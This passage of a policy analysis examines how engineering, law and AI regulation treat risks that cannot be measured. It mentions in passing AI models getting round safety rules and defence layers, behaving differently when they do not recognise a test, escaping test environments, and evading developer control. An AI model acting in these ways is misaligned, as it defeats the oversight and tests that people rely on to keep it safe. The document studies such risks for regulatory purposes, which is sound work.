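A table already lists the correct advice for every combination of positions and speeds, but it needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes. Christensen and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. They then checked every entry and built a second, smaller table of the entries that a network got wrong. In use, the system looks up the situation in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

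The part that advises on turns has about 2.15 million entries. The networks got 99.65% of them right, leaving about 7,500 for the smaller table to correct. The part that advises on climbing and descending has about 36 million entries, and the networks got 97.77% of them right. The combined system agrees with the original at every entry, and the two parts together take up less than 230 megabytes. With a less accurate network, the combined system would still match the original but would need a larger table of corrections.

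This guarantee has limits. Real aircraft also fly between the table's grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. In the turning table, neighbouring headings are about 9 degrees apart. The full operational system would also have far more entries. If the original table gives bad advice, the combined system will reproduce it exactly.

Even so, the example helps show what makes AI hard to certify. Zietsman attributes the difficulty to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The collision networks are deterministic, but to verify them, Christensen and colleagues also needed the right answer for every entry, which someone had already specified. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, and nobody has a table of correct answers to them.

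### Do all dangerous industries work this way?

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and concluded that all five combine deterministic guarantees with probabilities. They argue that AI regulation should do the same, and that the probability of some AI harms "must be zero".

The comparison is convincing for nuclear power and aviation, but the label "deterministic" covers very different things in the other industries. In cybersecurity, Touzet and colleagues' examples include a widely used score that rates the severity of software flaws but guarantees nothing. In finance, regulators require banks to show that they would survive a specified recession or market crash, but passing that test is only weak evidence that they would survive a different kind of crisis.

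The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, hardly uses probabilities. The Navy created it after losing the submarine Thresher and all 129 people aboard in 1963. To certify a submarine, engineers must show that the hull will stay watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding, using evidence others can verify, such as measurements and material tests. The programme does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities mainly for new technology that does not yet have verifiable evidence, for example to estimate the fire risk from lithium-ion batteries.

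The guarantees in these industries also do not reduce the probability of harm to zero. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing one engine at the worst moment of take-off. In 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an Airbus leaving New York, and the pilots had to land on the Hudson River. The engine rule covers the loss of only one engine, just as a reactor's pipe-break analysis assumes no more than one additional failure. These rules are therefore a precedent for requiring AI systems to withstand specified failures, but not for achieving zero risk.

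Touzet and colleagues themselves doubt that current AI could meet such a requirement. Developers cannot list the credible accidents for a system that people use in countless ways, and a model may find a way around a safety rule. Nobody can safely test a loss of control by letting it happen. They recommend more research into AI designs that engineers could prove safe.

### Which tools work for a trained model?

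A regulator could apply one part of the assurance-level scheme directly to AI: setting the required rigour by the worst possible harm, which does not require understanding the model. Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage would not work, because the parts of a trained model have no specified function. A regulator who kept the levels without these checks would need other evidence to justify trusting a model at the highest level.

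Defence in depth transfers best to AI when the layers are outside the model. An AI agent without access to a bank's payment system cannot make a payment, whatever is happening inside it. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A developer can also use one model to monitor another, but two models with similar training may fail in the same cases, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Unlike the steam and water in a reactor, a model can also search for gaps in the layers, so they must be designed to withstand this.

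Safety margins are harder to transfer to AI. A developer could stop well short of a capability threshold, but it is hard to judge whether that margin is large enough without knowing the score at which serious harm becomes possible. A declared operational domain works for a model with a narrow task, such as recognising runways, but a general-purpose model has no natural limits on its use.

Service records can accumulate quickly for a popular AI model, but they lose much of their value when the developer replaces it. Aviation has a related rule for software tools that makers use in certification. If a maker changes a tool, or the setting in which it uses the tool, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Zietsman explains that the maker has to show that a new setting is equivalent to the old one, and that a changed tool needs a new assessment of whatever the change affects. A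 regulator could put the same burden on AI developers, but a developer who cannot say what a round of training changed inside a model would have little basis for reusing the old evidence.

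## What does it mean not to rule out an unknown risk?

Aviation and nuclear regulators assume that their lists of failure modes may be incomplete. In debates about newer technologies, people often turn this assumption into the principle that nobody should rule out an unknown risk. The principle can mean at least three things, which require very different amounts of caution.

- The reporting rule: do not report an unknown risk as zero.
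- The margin rule: leave room for the unknown risk when deciding whether a system is safe enough.
- The restriction rule: restrict the activity until someone has put an upper limit on the unknown risk.

Suppose the listed failure modes of a system have a total probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and the risk threshold is 1 in 10,000. Under the reporting rule, the analyst must add that this figure covers only the listed part and that u, the unlisted part, has no known limit. The regulator may still approve the system. Under the margin rule, the regulator might reserve nine tenths of the threshold for u, which leaves 1 in 100,000 for the listed failure modes, so the system just passes. Under the restriction rule, the system stays out of general use until evidence shows that u is at most 9 in 100,000.

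An argument for one rule does not automatically support a stricter one. The reporting rule follows from arithmetic, because omitting a term is the same as setting it to zero. A regulator applying the margin rule also has to judge how large u might be. Under the restriction rule, the regulator must also judge that waiting does less harm than going ahead.

### How to report ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to follow the reporting rule. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are known to be blank, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. Someone who must give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that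 number doesn't show that half the die is unseen.

The distinction between missing evidence and evidence of safety matters when analysts combine expert opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a technology will cause a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the analyst instead treats the remaining 85% and 80% as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method of combining the opinions gives 4.2%, less than a seventh of the first figure.

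Lohn acknowledges that different ways of combining the numbers can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that experts may judge their own ignorance poorly. For a technology that hardly anyone has studied, an honest report would give a belief near 0 and a plausibility near 1, which a regulator can't do much with.

### When clean tests are evidence of safety

Testing can reduce ignorance, but the value of a clean result depends on whether the tests would have caught the problem. Let f be the probability, before testing, that a system has a hidden fault. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the tests reveal the fault if it exists. If a system without the fault always passes, Bayes' rule gives

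P(fault | clean tests) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

Suppose f is 10%, so that 100 out of 1,000 such systems have the fault. Tests that catch it half the time leave 50 faulty systems among the 950 that pass, or 5.3%. Tests that catch it 99% of the time leave one faulty system among the 901 that pass, or 0.11%. Tests that could never catch it leave the probability at 10%, no matter how many of them a system passes.

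If the detection rate is unknown, the chance of a fault could be anywhere between 0 and 10%. A tester who considers detection rates of 50% and 99% equally likely should conclude that there is about a 2.8% chance of a fault. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the detection rate is only 50%.

More testing helps only if the new tests could find what the old ones missed. Seven independent rounds that find nothing, each with a detection rate of 50%, would bring the 10% probability of a fault down to about 0.09%. But if there is an even chance that the fault, if it exists, is of a kind these tests can never reveal, no number of rounds will bring the probability below about 5.3%.

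The 28-day trial of felbamate, for example, had a detection rate of almost zero for bone marrow failure, which took longer to appear. Tests also have a low detection rate for a fault that appears only when an AI model does not recognise the situation as a test. Testers can estimate d by planting faults and counting how many the tests find. This estimate may be too high for faults that nobody has imagined, because testers can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

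### Uncertainty and ignorance

The policy researcher Andy Stirling classifies incomplete knowledge by how well people understand the possible outcomes and by how well they understand the likelihoods of those outcomes.

| | Likelihoods well understood | Likelihoods poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes well understood | Risk | Uncertainty |
| Outcomes disputed or unknown | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

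*Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, by Gen Re, which insures other insurers, illustrates the top row with two urns of 20 marbles each. One urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so the chance of drawing amber is 1 in 20 and an insurer can price a bet on it. The other urn is frosted, so nobody can see the colours and the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. To extend the example, ambiguity would mean that the players disagree about which colour counts as a loss, and ignorance would mean that the urn might contain something other than marbles.

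Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a classic case of ignorance. Manufacturers adopted them for refrigerators in the 1930s because they were nonflammable and not very poisonous. Until 1974 nobody had suggested that they could destroy the ozone layer, so nobody could have looked up the probability or tested for the harm.

Most versions of the precautionary principle deal with uncertainty rather than ignorance. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reports more than 20 definitions and compares three by strictness. Governments adopted the best-known one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 statement from a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, drops the conditions about cost and seriousness and puts the burden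 of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest version, from Blackwelder in 2002, would prevent an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

Kaivanto reads Blackwelder's version as a demand for 100% proof. The restriction rule is less strict because it requires an upper limit on the unknown risk, not proof that the risk is zero.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) includes measures similar to all three rules. It calls for scientists to report the remaining uncertainties along with their findings. It describes how assessors set a safe daily intake for a chemical using a safety factor, which is larger when the data are more uncertain. It also discusses prior approval, in which the law treats a product as dangerous until its maker shows it is safe. But the Commission says precautionary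 measures must be proportionate, open to review and not aimed at zero risk. It counts funding research or warning the public as possible responses. European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) likewise reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for specific measures such as bans.

The Commission allows use of the precautionary principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect, which by definition no one has done for an unknown risk. Prior approval does not depend on identifying the effect first. The makers of felbamate had to run trials before selling it, and those trials would have revealed a common fatal side effect whether or not anyone had predicted it. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, EU law puts the burden of proof on producers for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers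 have to demonstrate the danger, and regulators may shift the burden to producers only case by case.

### What courts have required

In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people. Pfizer, the only maker of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. It had a strong argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

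In 1999 the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that a judge had refused to suspend the ban, since the risk could not be ruled out and the consequences would be very serious. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that in the full ruling in 2002 the court would not accept a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", but did not require conclusive evidence. In its press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the court also rejected "zero risk" as a standard.

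The court upheld the ban. The EU had several studies to support it, including an experiment on live rats that provided new evidence of resistance spreading. The EU could depart from its committee's opinion if its reasons were of comparable scientific quality. The court also upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, a drug on which the committee had given no opinion, because enough was known about the risks from related antibiotics.

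American courts have been both stricter and more lenient, depending on the statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had little evidence of danger at 10 parts per million and relied on the assumption that no level was safe. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in an opinion that *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances* calls "lengthy and confusing". Its main requirement is that OSHA must find that workers face a significant risk before setting a limit, because "safe" does not mean "risk-free".

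Under the leading opinion in the benzene case, a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance significant. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions. It then produced risk estimates and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

The Environmental Protection Agency had an easier time regulating lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that this required proof of harm. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Ethyl Corp v Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority described such agencies as "unequipped with crystal balls", accepted that they sometimes have to decide with little or no evidence, and held that the agency could assess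 the risk and act before the harm occurred. The dissenting judges saw no real difference between potential and actual harm, a view that would leave little room for precaution. The majority also deferred heavily to the agency's reading of the statute, which courts have been less willing to do since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024.

All three cases concerned a named substance, a specific harm and a plausible way for the substance to cause that harm. A regulator who could say only that a product might cause some harm nobody had thought of would probably fail the test in Pfizer and could not make the finding that the benzene decision requires. Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring prior approval, which makes the applicant produce the evidence.

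### Does the principle forbid everything?

Everything has unknown risks, so critics object that the principle is either trivial or absurd. This doesn't undermine the reporting rule, since a pencil maker loses nothing by admitting that u is not exactly zero. It is a serious problem for the restriction rule, which would ban pencils along with untested reactors unless their unknown risks differ in some relevant way. One difference is that centuries of ordinary use put an upper bound on the unknown risk of pencils.

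The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more damaging criticism that precaution has risks of its own, so a principle that forbids every risky choice also forbids the precaution. OECD's *The PP and innovation* cites his warning about a "paralysing effect". A regulator who delays a new drug may spare patients an unknown side effect, but other patients may die without the drug. The OECD also points out that countries that avoid a low-carbon energy source such as nuclear power often use a higher-carbon one instead, which has dangers too.

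Kaivanto's answer is to count the costs of both mistakes. In a simple version, let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, H the loss from wrongly allowing it, and L the loss from wrongly restricting it. Restriction has the lower expected loss if

p × H > (1 − p) × L

If H is 1,000 times L, restriction is the better choice whenever p is above about 1 in 1,000. Kaivanto's fuller model also has a middle range in which the regulator does best to wait and monitor. That range disappears if the regulator cannot use the available science to tell harmful technologies from harmless ones, and the regulator must then choose on expected costs alone. Kaivanto recommends "regulatory sandboxes", trials of limited length and scale, because they reduce H while the regulator learns more.

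Nobody knows p for an unknown risk, which weakens this reply. But the regulator only has to judge which side of the dividing line p falls on, and sometimes that is easy even when p is uncertain by a factor of 100. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower form of precaution for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

Another complaint is that no evidence could satisfy the principle, because nobody can prove there are no unknown harms. This is a fair criticism of Blackwelder's version. But the restriction rule requires only a bound on the risk, which testing can often supply if the limit is modest. To apply the rule fairly, a regulator has to say in advance what limit would be enough. A limit of one in a billion would amount to a ban unless other evidence could establish what testing can't.

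The opposite default, like Blackwelder's, sets a burden of proof that is impossible to meet for unknown risks. Kaivanto quotes Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", who would allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. Nobody can make that case before someone has identified the harm.

### Should unreliable forecasts guide policy?

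Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that there are "unknown unknowns" but object to policies that rely on numerical forecasts of human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to use personal judgement, but forecasters' estimates differ enormously.

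A good track record would not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports one below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse than one who reports the true probabilities. Someone could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000 for an entire career, and nobody could tell from the scores.

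They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this political principle would invalidate a great deal of existing law, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also argues that forecasters can break the risk of human extinction from AI into parts that have precedents, then multiply the estimates for each part. The precedents are AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks, systems that have pursued the wrong goals, and species that humans have driven extinct.

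Multiplying uncertain probabilities does not remove the uncertainty. If three probabilities could each be anywhere from 5% to 50%, their product could be anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 8. Tokson's precedents are good reasons not to treat the risk as zero, but they do not provide an estimate precise enough to answer Narayanan and Kapoor.

Tokson's stronger argument doesn't depend on a precise probability. Under a "maximin" strategy, a regulator compares the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Deciding which outcomes to include is difficult. If any conceivable disaster counts, an opponent of restrictions can imagine a plague that only an unrestricted AI would have cured in time. Tokson limits the strategy to technologies that create a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, so the regulator must still make a rough judgement of probability.

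He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more as evidence that the risk is nontrivial. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such figures are too high. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't show whether their extinction estimates are too high or too low.

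Unreliable forecasts are a poor basis for the restriction rule, but they do not justify breaking the reporting rule, because an unreliable estimate is not an estimate of zero. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that the uncertainty also applies to their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in that claim. Their remaining argument is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom. People who think it lies with those who impose a danger on others will reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

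### Can anyone prevent a harm that nobody has foreseen?

Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. The usual process is to identify a risk, analyse it, treat it and monitor the result. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), an earlier post from AEI, which also published Howell's report, explains that an unknown risk cannot be identified, so none of the later steps can begin. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. She recommends rules for specific uses, along with insurance and other ways to compensate victims.

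She is right that a company cannot treat a risk it has not identified. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly concludes that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use. But some protections, such as the containment building at Three Mile Island, do not depend on a list. Limiting the number of users also caps the damage from any fault, including one that nobody foresaw.

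The legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends preparedness of this general kind, modelled on public health, finance and climate policy. Regulators would use varied measures that they can scale up quickly and that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They would also give more weight to worst-case outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Compensation also has limits. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, and that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and struggles with five more. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, people harmed by AI are at a persistent disadvantage when they sue because they have to trace the harm to its cause. An insurer or company also could not fully pay for a catastrophe whose cost exceeded its assets.

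According to the AEI post, a regulator may still prevent the release of a technology when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent, after weighing the worst cases of releasing it and of holding it back. On this view, the disagreement is about when the restriction rule is justified.

### Telling one unknown risk from another

A regulator can't measure a harm that nobody has identified, but can often observe features of a technology that make an unknown harm more likely or more severe. Four candidate features are novelty, scale, irreversibility and how quickly harm would become apparent.

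Novelty is the only one of the four that bears directly on how likely an unknown harm is. The Delta rocket, developed from an earlier model, had little hidden risk in its early years, unlike the Molniya and Soyuz rockets. A new product can also resemble older ones so closely that their record is evidence of its risks, as the EU court accepted when it let regulators judge bacitracin zinc by related antibiotics. An AI model's novelty may not be visible at first. Kolt notes that a model may have abilities that nobody has tested for, and that these can bring unknown risks.

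Scale determines how many people a technology reaches before anyone can react. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the harm takes two months to appear. A company that starts with 1,000 users will probably harm none of them. According to Kolt, ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months. If the harmful product grew that fast, it would harm 10,000 people before the earliest users showed any symptoms.

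A mistake is worse when it can't be reversed, and the court in Pfizer took this into account when it called antibiotic resistance "virtually irreversible". An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one after publishing the model's weights for anyone to copy. Restrictions can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug, so irreversibility does not always favour caution.

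If harm shows quickly, a regulator can allow a small trial and stop it at the first sign of trouble. This doesn't help if the first harm is a catastrophe. The European Commission considers precaution most necessary when harm might surface ten or twenty years later, because regulators can reduce such a risk only at the time of exposure. The OECD reports a related point from the European Environment Agency, that by the time clear evidence of harm arrives, the maker may have changed the technology and can again claim it is safe.

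Past cases give some idea of how well the four features work.

| Technology | New at the time? | Scale of exposure | Could people reverse it? | How soon would harm show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1930s | Yes | Eventually worldwide | Not for decades | After decades |
| Antibiotics in animal feed, 1998 | No | Much of the population | Hardly | After years |
| Felbamate, 1993 | Yes | About 110,000 patients in a year | Only by preventing new cases | After months |
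| Driverless cars | Yes | A few people per car | Yes, by stopping the fleet | Usually at once |
| Mobile phones, 1990s | Yes | Eventually worldwide | Yes, by stopping use | Possibly after decades |

CFCs had all four features, so a regulator would have had reason to be cautious about them without knowing about the ozone layer. A regulator who looked only at novelty would have ignored the antibiotics, which farmers had used for many years. Mobile phones were as new as CFCs had been, spread as widely and could have caused harm just as slowly, yet decades of research have not established that they cause brain cancer. Banning phones until someone ruled out a delayed cancer would have kept them off the market for a generation. Phones differ from CFCs mainly in reversibility. People can stop using a phone as soon as a danger is discovered, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades after production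 ends.

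## How do AI laws and company policies treat risks that cannot be measured?

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules for frontier AI before anyone could measure most of its risks. The rules differ on whether a developer must quantify the risk, whether it must consider unforeseeable harms, and who is put at a disadvantage when evidence is missing. The EU, California and New York have not set a maximum probability of catastrophe for AI, although the FAA sets such limits for aircraft failures.

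### Europe accepts a word instead of a number

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

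A signatory to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk it identifies, but the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a rating such as "moderate" is enough. The Code also suggests giving a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The top of such a range could serve as a risk bound if the company had evidence for it, but a rating of "moderate" sets no upper limit.

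The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets measurable tiers, which are essentially capability thresholds, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, users who get round the safeguards, and similar assessments having been inaccurate in the past. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Under the Code, the company itself proposes and justifies both the tiers and the size of the margin.

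Suppose a company sets a tier's threshold at a 40% success rate on a type of hacking task, and its model solves 4 tasks out of 20. The measured rate is 20%, half the threshold, but with so few tasks the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 40%, so chance alone could account for the gap. The company would need a wider margin to also allow for abilities that its testers failed to bring out.

The Code's preamble mentions the precautionary principle for risks where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment", but concludes only that companies should extrapolate trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Other provisions put more of the burden of missing evidence on companies. Companies that sign the Code will often have to use state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. A company that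 searches for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none must treat the missing evaluation as a possible source of extra uncertainty.

Missing evidence can also count in a company's favour. A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk from a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm, find no higher scores on relevant benchmarks, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model need not have gone through the full assessment. It can qualify because it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

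### What counts as foreseeable?

Under the AI Act, a risk can qualify as systemic because of a model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The Code also requires companies to search for risks that it does not name. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as covering "a range of foreseeable harms", which reflects only the part of the Act's definition about effects.

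The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. Their testing must include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". This search can reveal some previously unknown risks, but any it misses get no estimate or tier.

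The Code comes closest to addressing u, the risk from unlisted failure modes, when it requires a company to justify "the overall systemic risk" as well as each identified risk. A strict regulator could ask how much of the overall figure the company has allowed for unidentified risks, but the Code does not explicitly require such an allowance.

A company cannot normally escape a "reasonably foreseeable" standard by refusing to look for risks, because the test is what a competent developer would have foreseen. But competent developers do not yet have good methods for finding risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If the whole industry searches poorly, a company can miss a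 serious danger and still meet the industry's standard.

### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The text, which the legislation archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single very harmful incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

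- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the model's conduct as alternative criteria for a catastrophic risk, but the statute requires both. Bad medical advice that harmed thousands of people one at a time would therefore not meet the statute's definition.

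The numbers in SB 53 describe the size of the harm, and the definition does not specify how likely a harm must be to count as "material". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds it chooses, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Releasing a dangerous model violates the law only if the developer breaks its own framework or another of the law's requirements in doing so.

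SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that has run few tests can safely report that it found no evidence of danger, but it would take a legal risk by claiming that there was no danger. The ban is a legal version of the reporting rule that nobody may report an unknown risk as zero, but it covers only foreseeable risks.

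Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain California's SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose their evidence, and gives the state some means of checking it. They consider this a first step and argue that California still needs a stronger evaluation system and enough information about serious incidents.

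Checking under California's law has barely begun. Companies must already report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The office must publish yearly summaries of these reports from 1 January 2027. By the same date, another state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that limits it to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislature recognised in the statute that models below the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

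New York came closer to a restriction with the version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But if a person misused the model, the developer would have been responsible only if the harm was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum called this standard narrower than California's. Read literally, it would exclude most of the risks in this debate, because a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening is not probable.

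Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Who has to make the case?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have made three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes from a copy Politico obtained.

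| Proposal | Checks on a model | Who has to make the case? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations verify it, and the government must approve it before release | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test it against government standards | The developer, to meet the standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations verify it, without binding federal safety standards | The government, if it wants to block the model |
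| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators assess it and its developer periodically | The government, before a federal judge |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the evidence about a model is consistent with a yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100. If a licensing authority required proof that the chance was below 1 in 10,000, the developer could not provide it and could not release the model. If the government instead had to prove in court that the chance was above 1 in 10,000, it would also fail, and the developer could release the model.

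Sponsors of the stricter bills argue mainly that companies should not judge their own products. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, says companies should "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Jacobs points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

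In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied advocacy groups made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory independent audits, because companies choose what to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters worry more that rules will not keep up with the technology. When Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July 2026, he wanted regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, now leads the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argues, in a statement reproduced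 by Capitol Releases, that AI is "hard to measure" and changes too fast for fixed rules. He favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Independent verifiers may adapt faster than a statute, but they would have the same inadequate tests as everyone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, whose severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". A licensing authority would also lack these methods, so it would have to refuse nearly every advanced model if it demanded conclusive tests, or else approve models largely on judgement.

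Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and see delay as its biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies may have replaced today's models several times by then.

Anthropic's draft puts the heaviest burden on the government. The Commerce Department could stop a release only by taking its evidence to a judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use. The danger would have to be on about the same scale as in SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. TechSpot does not mention a duty to report inconclusive tests.

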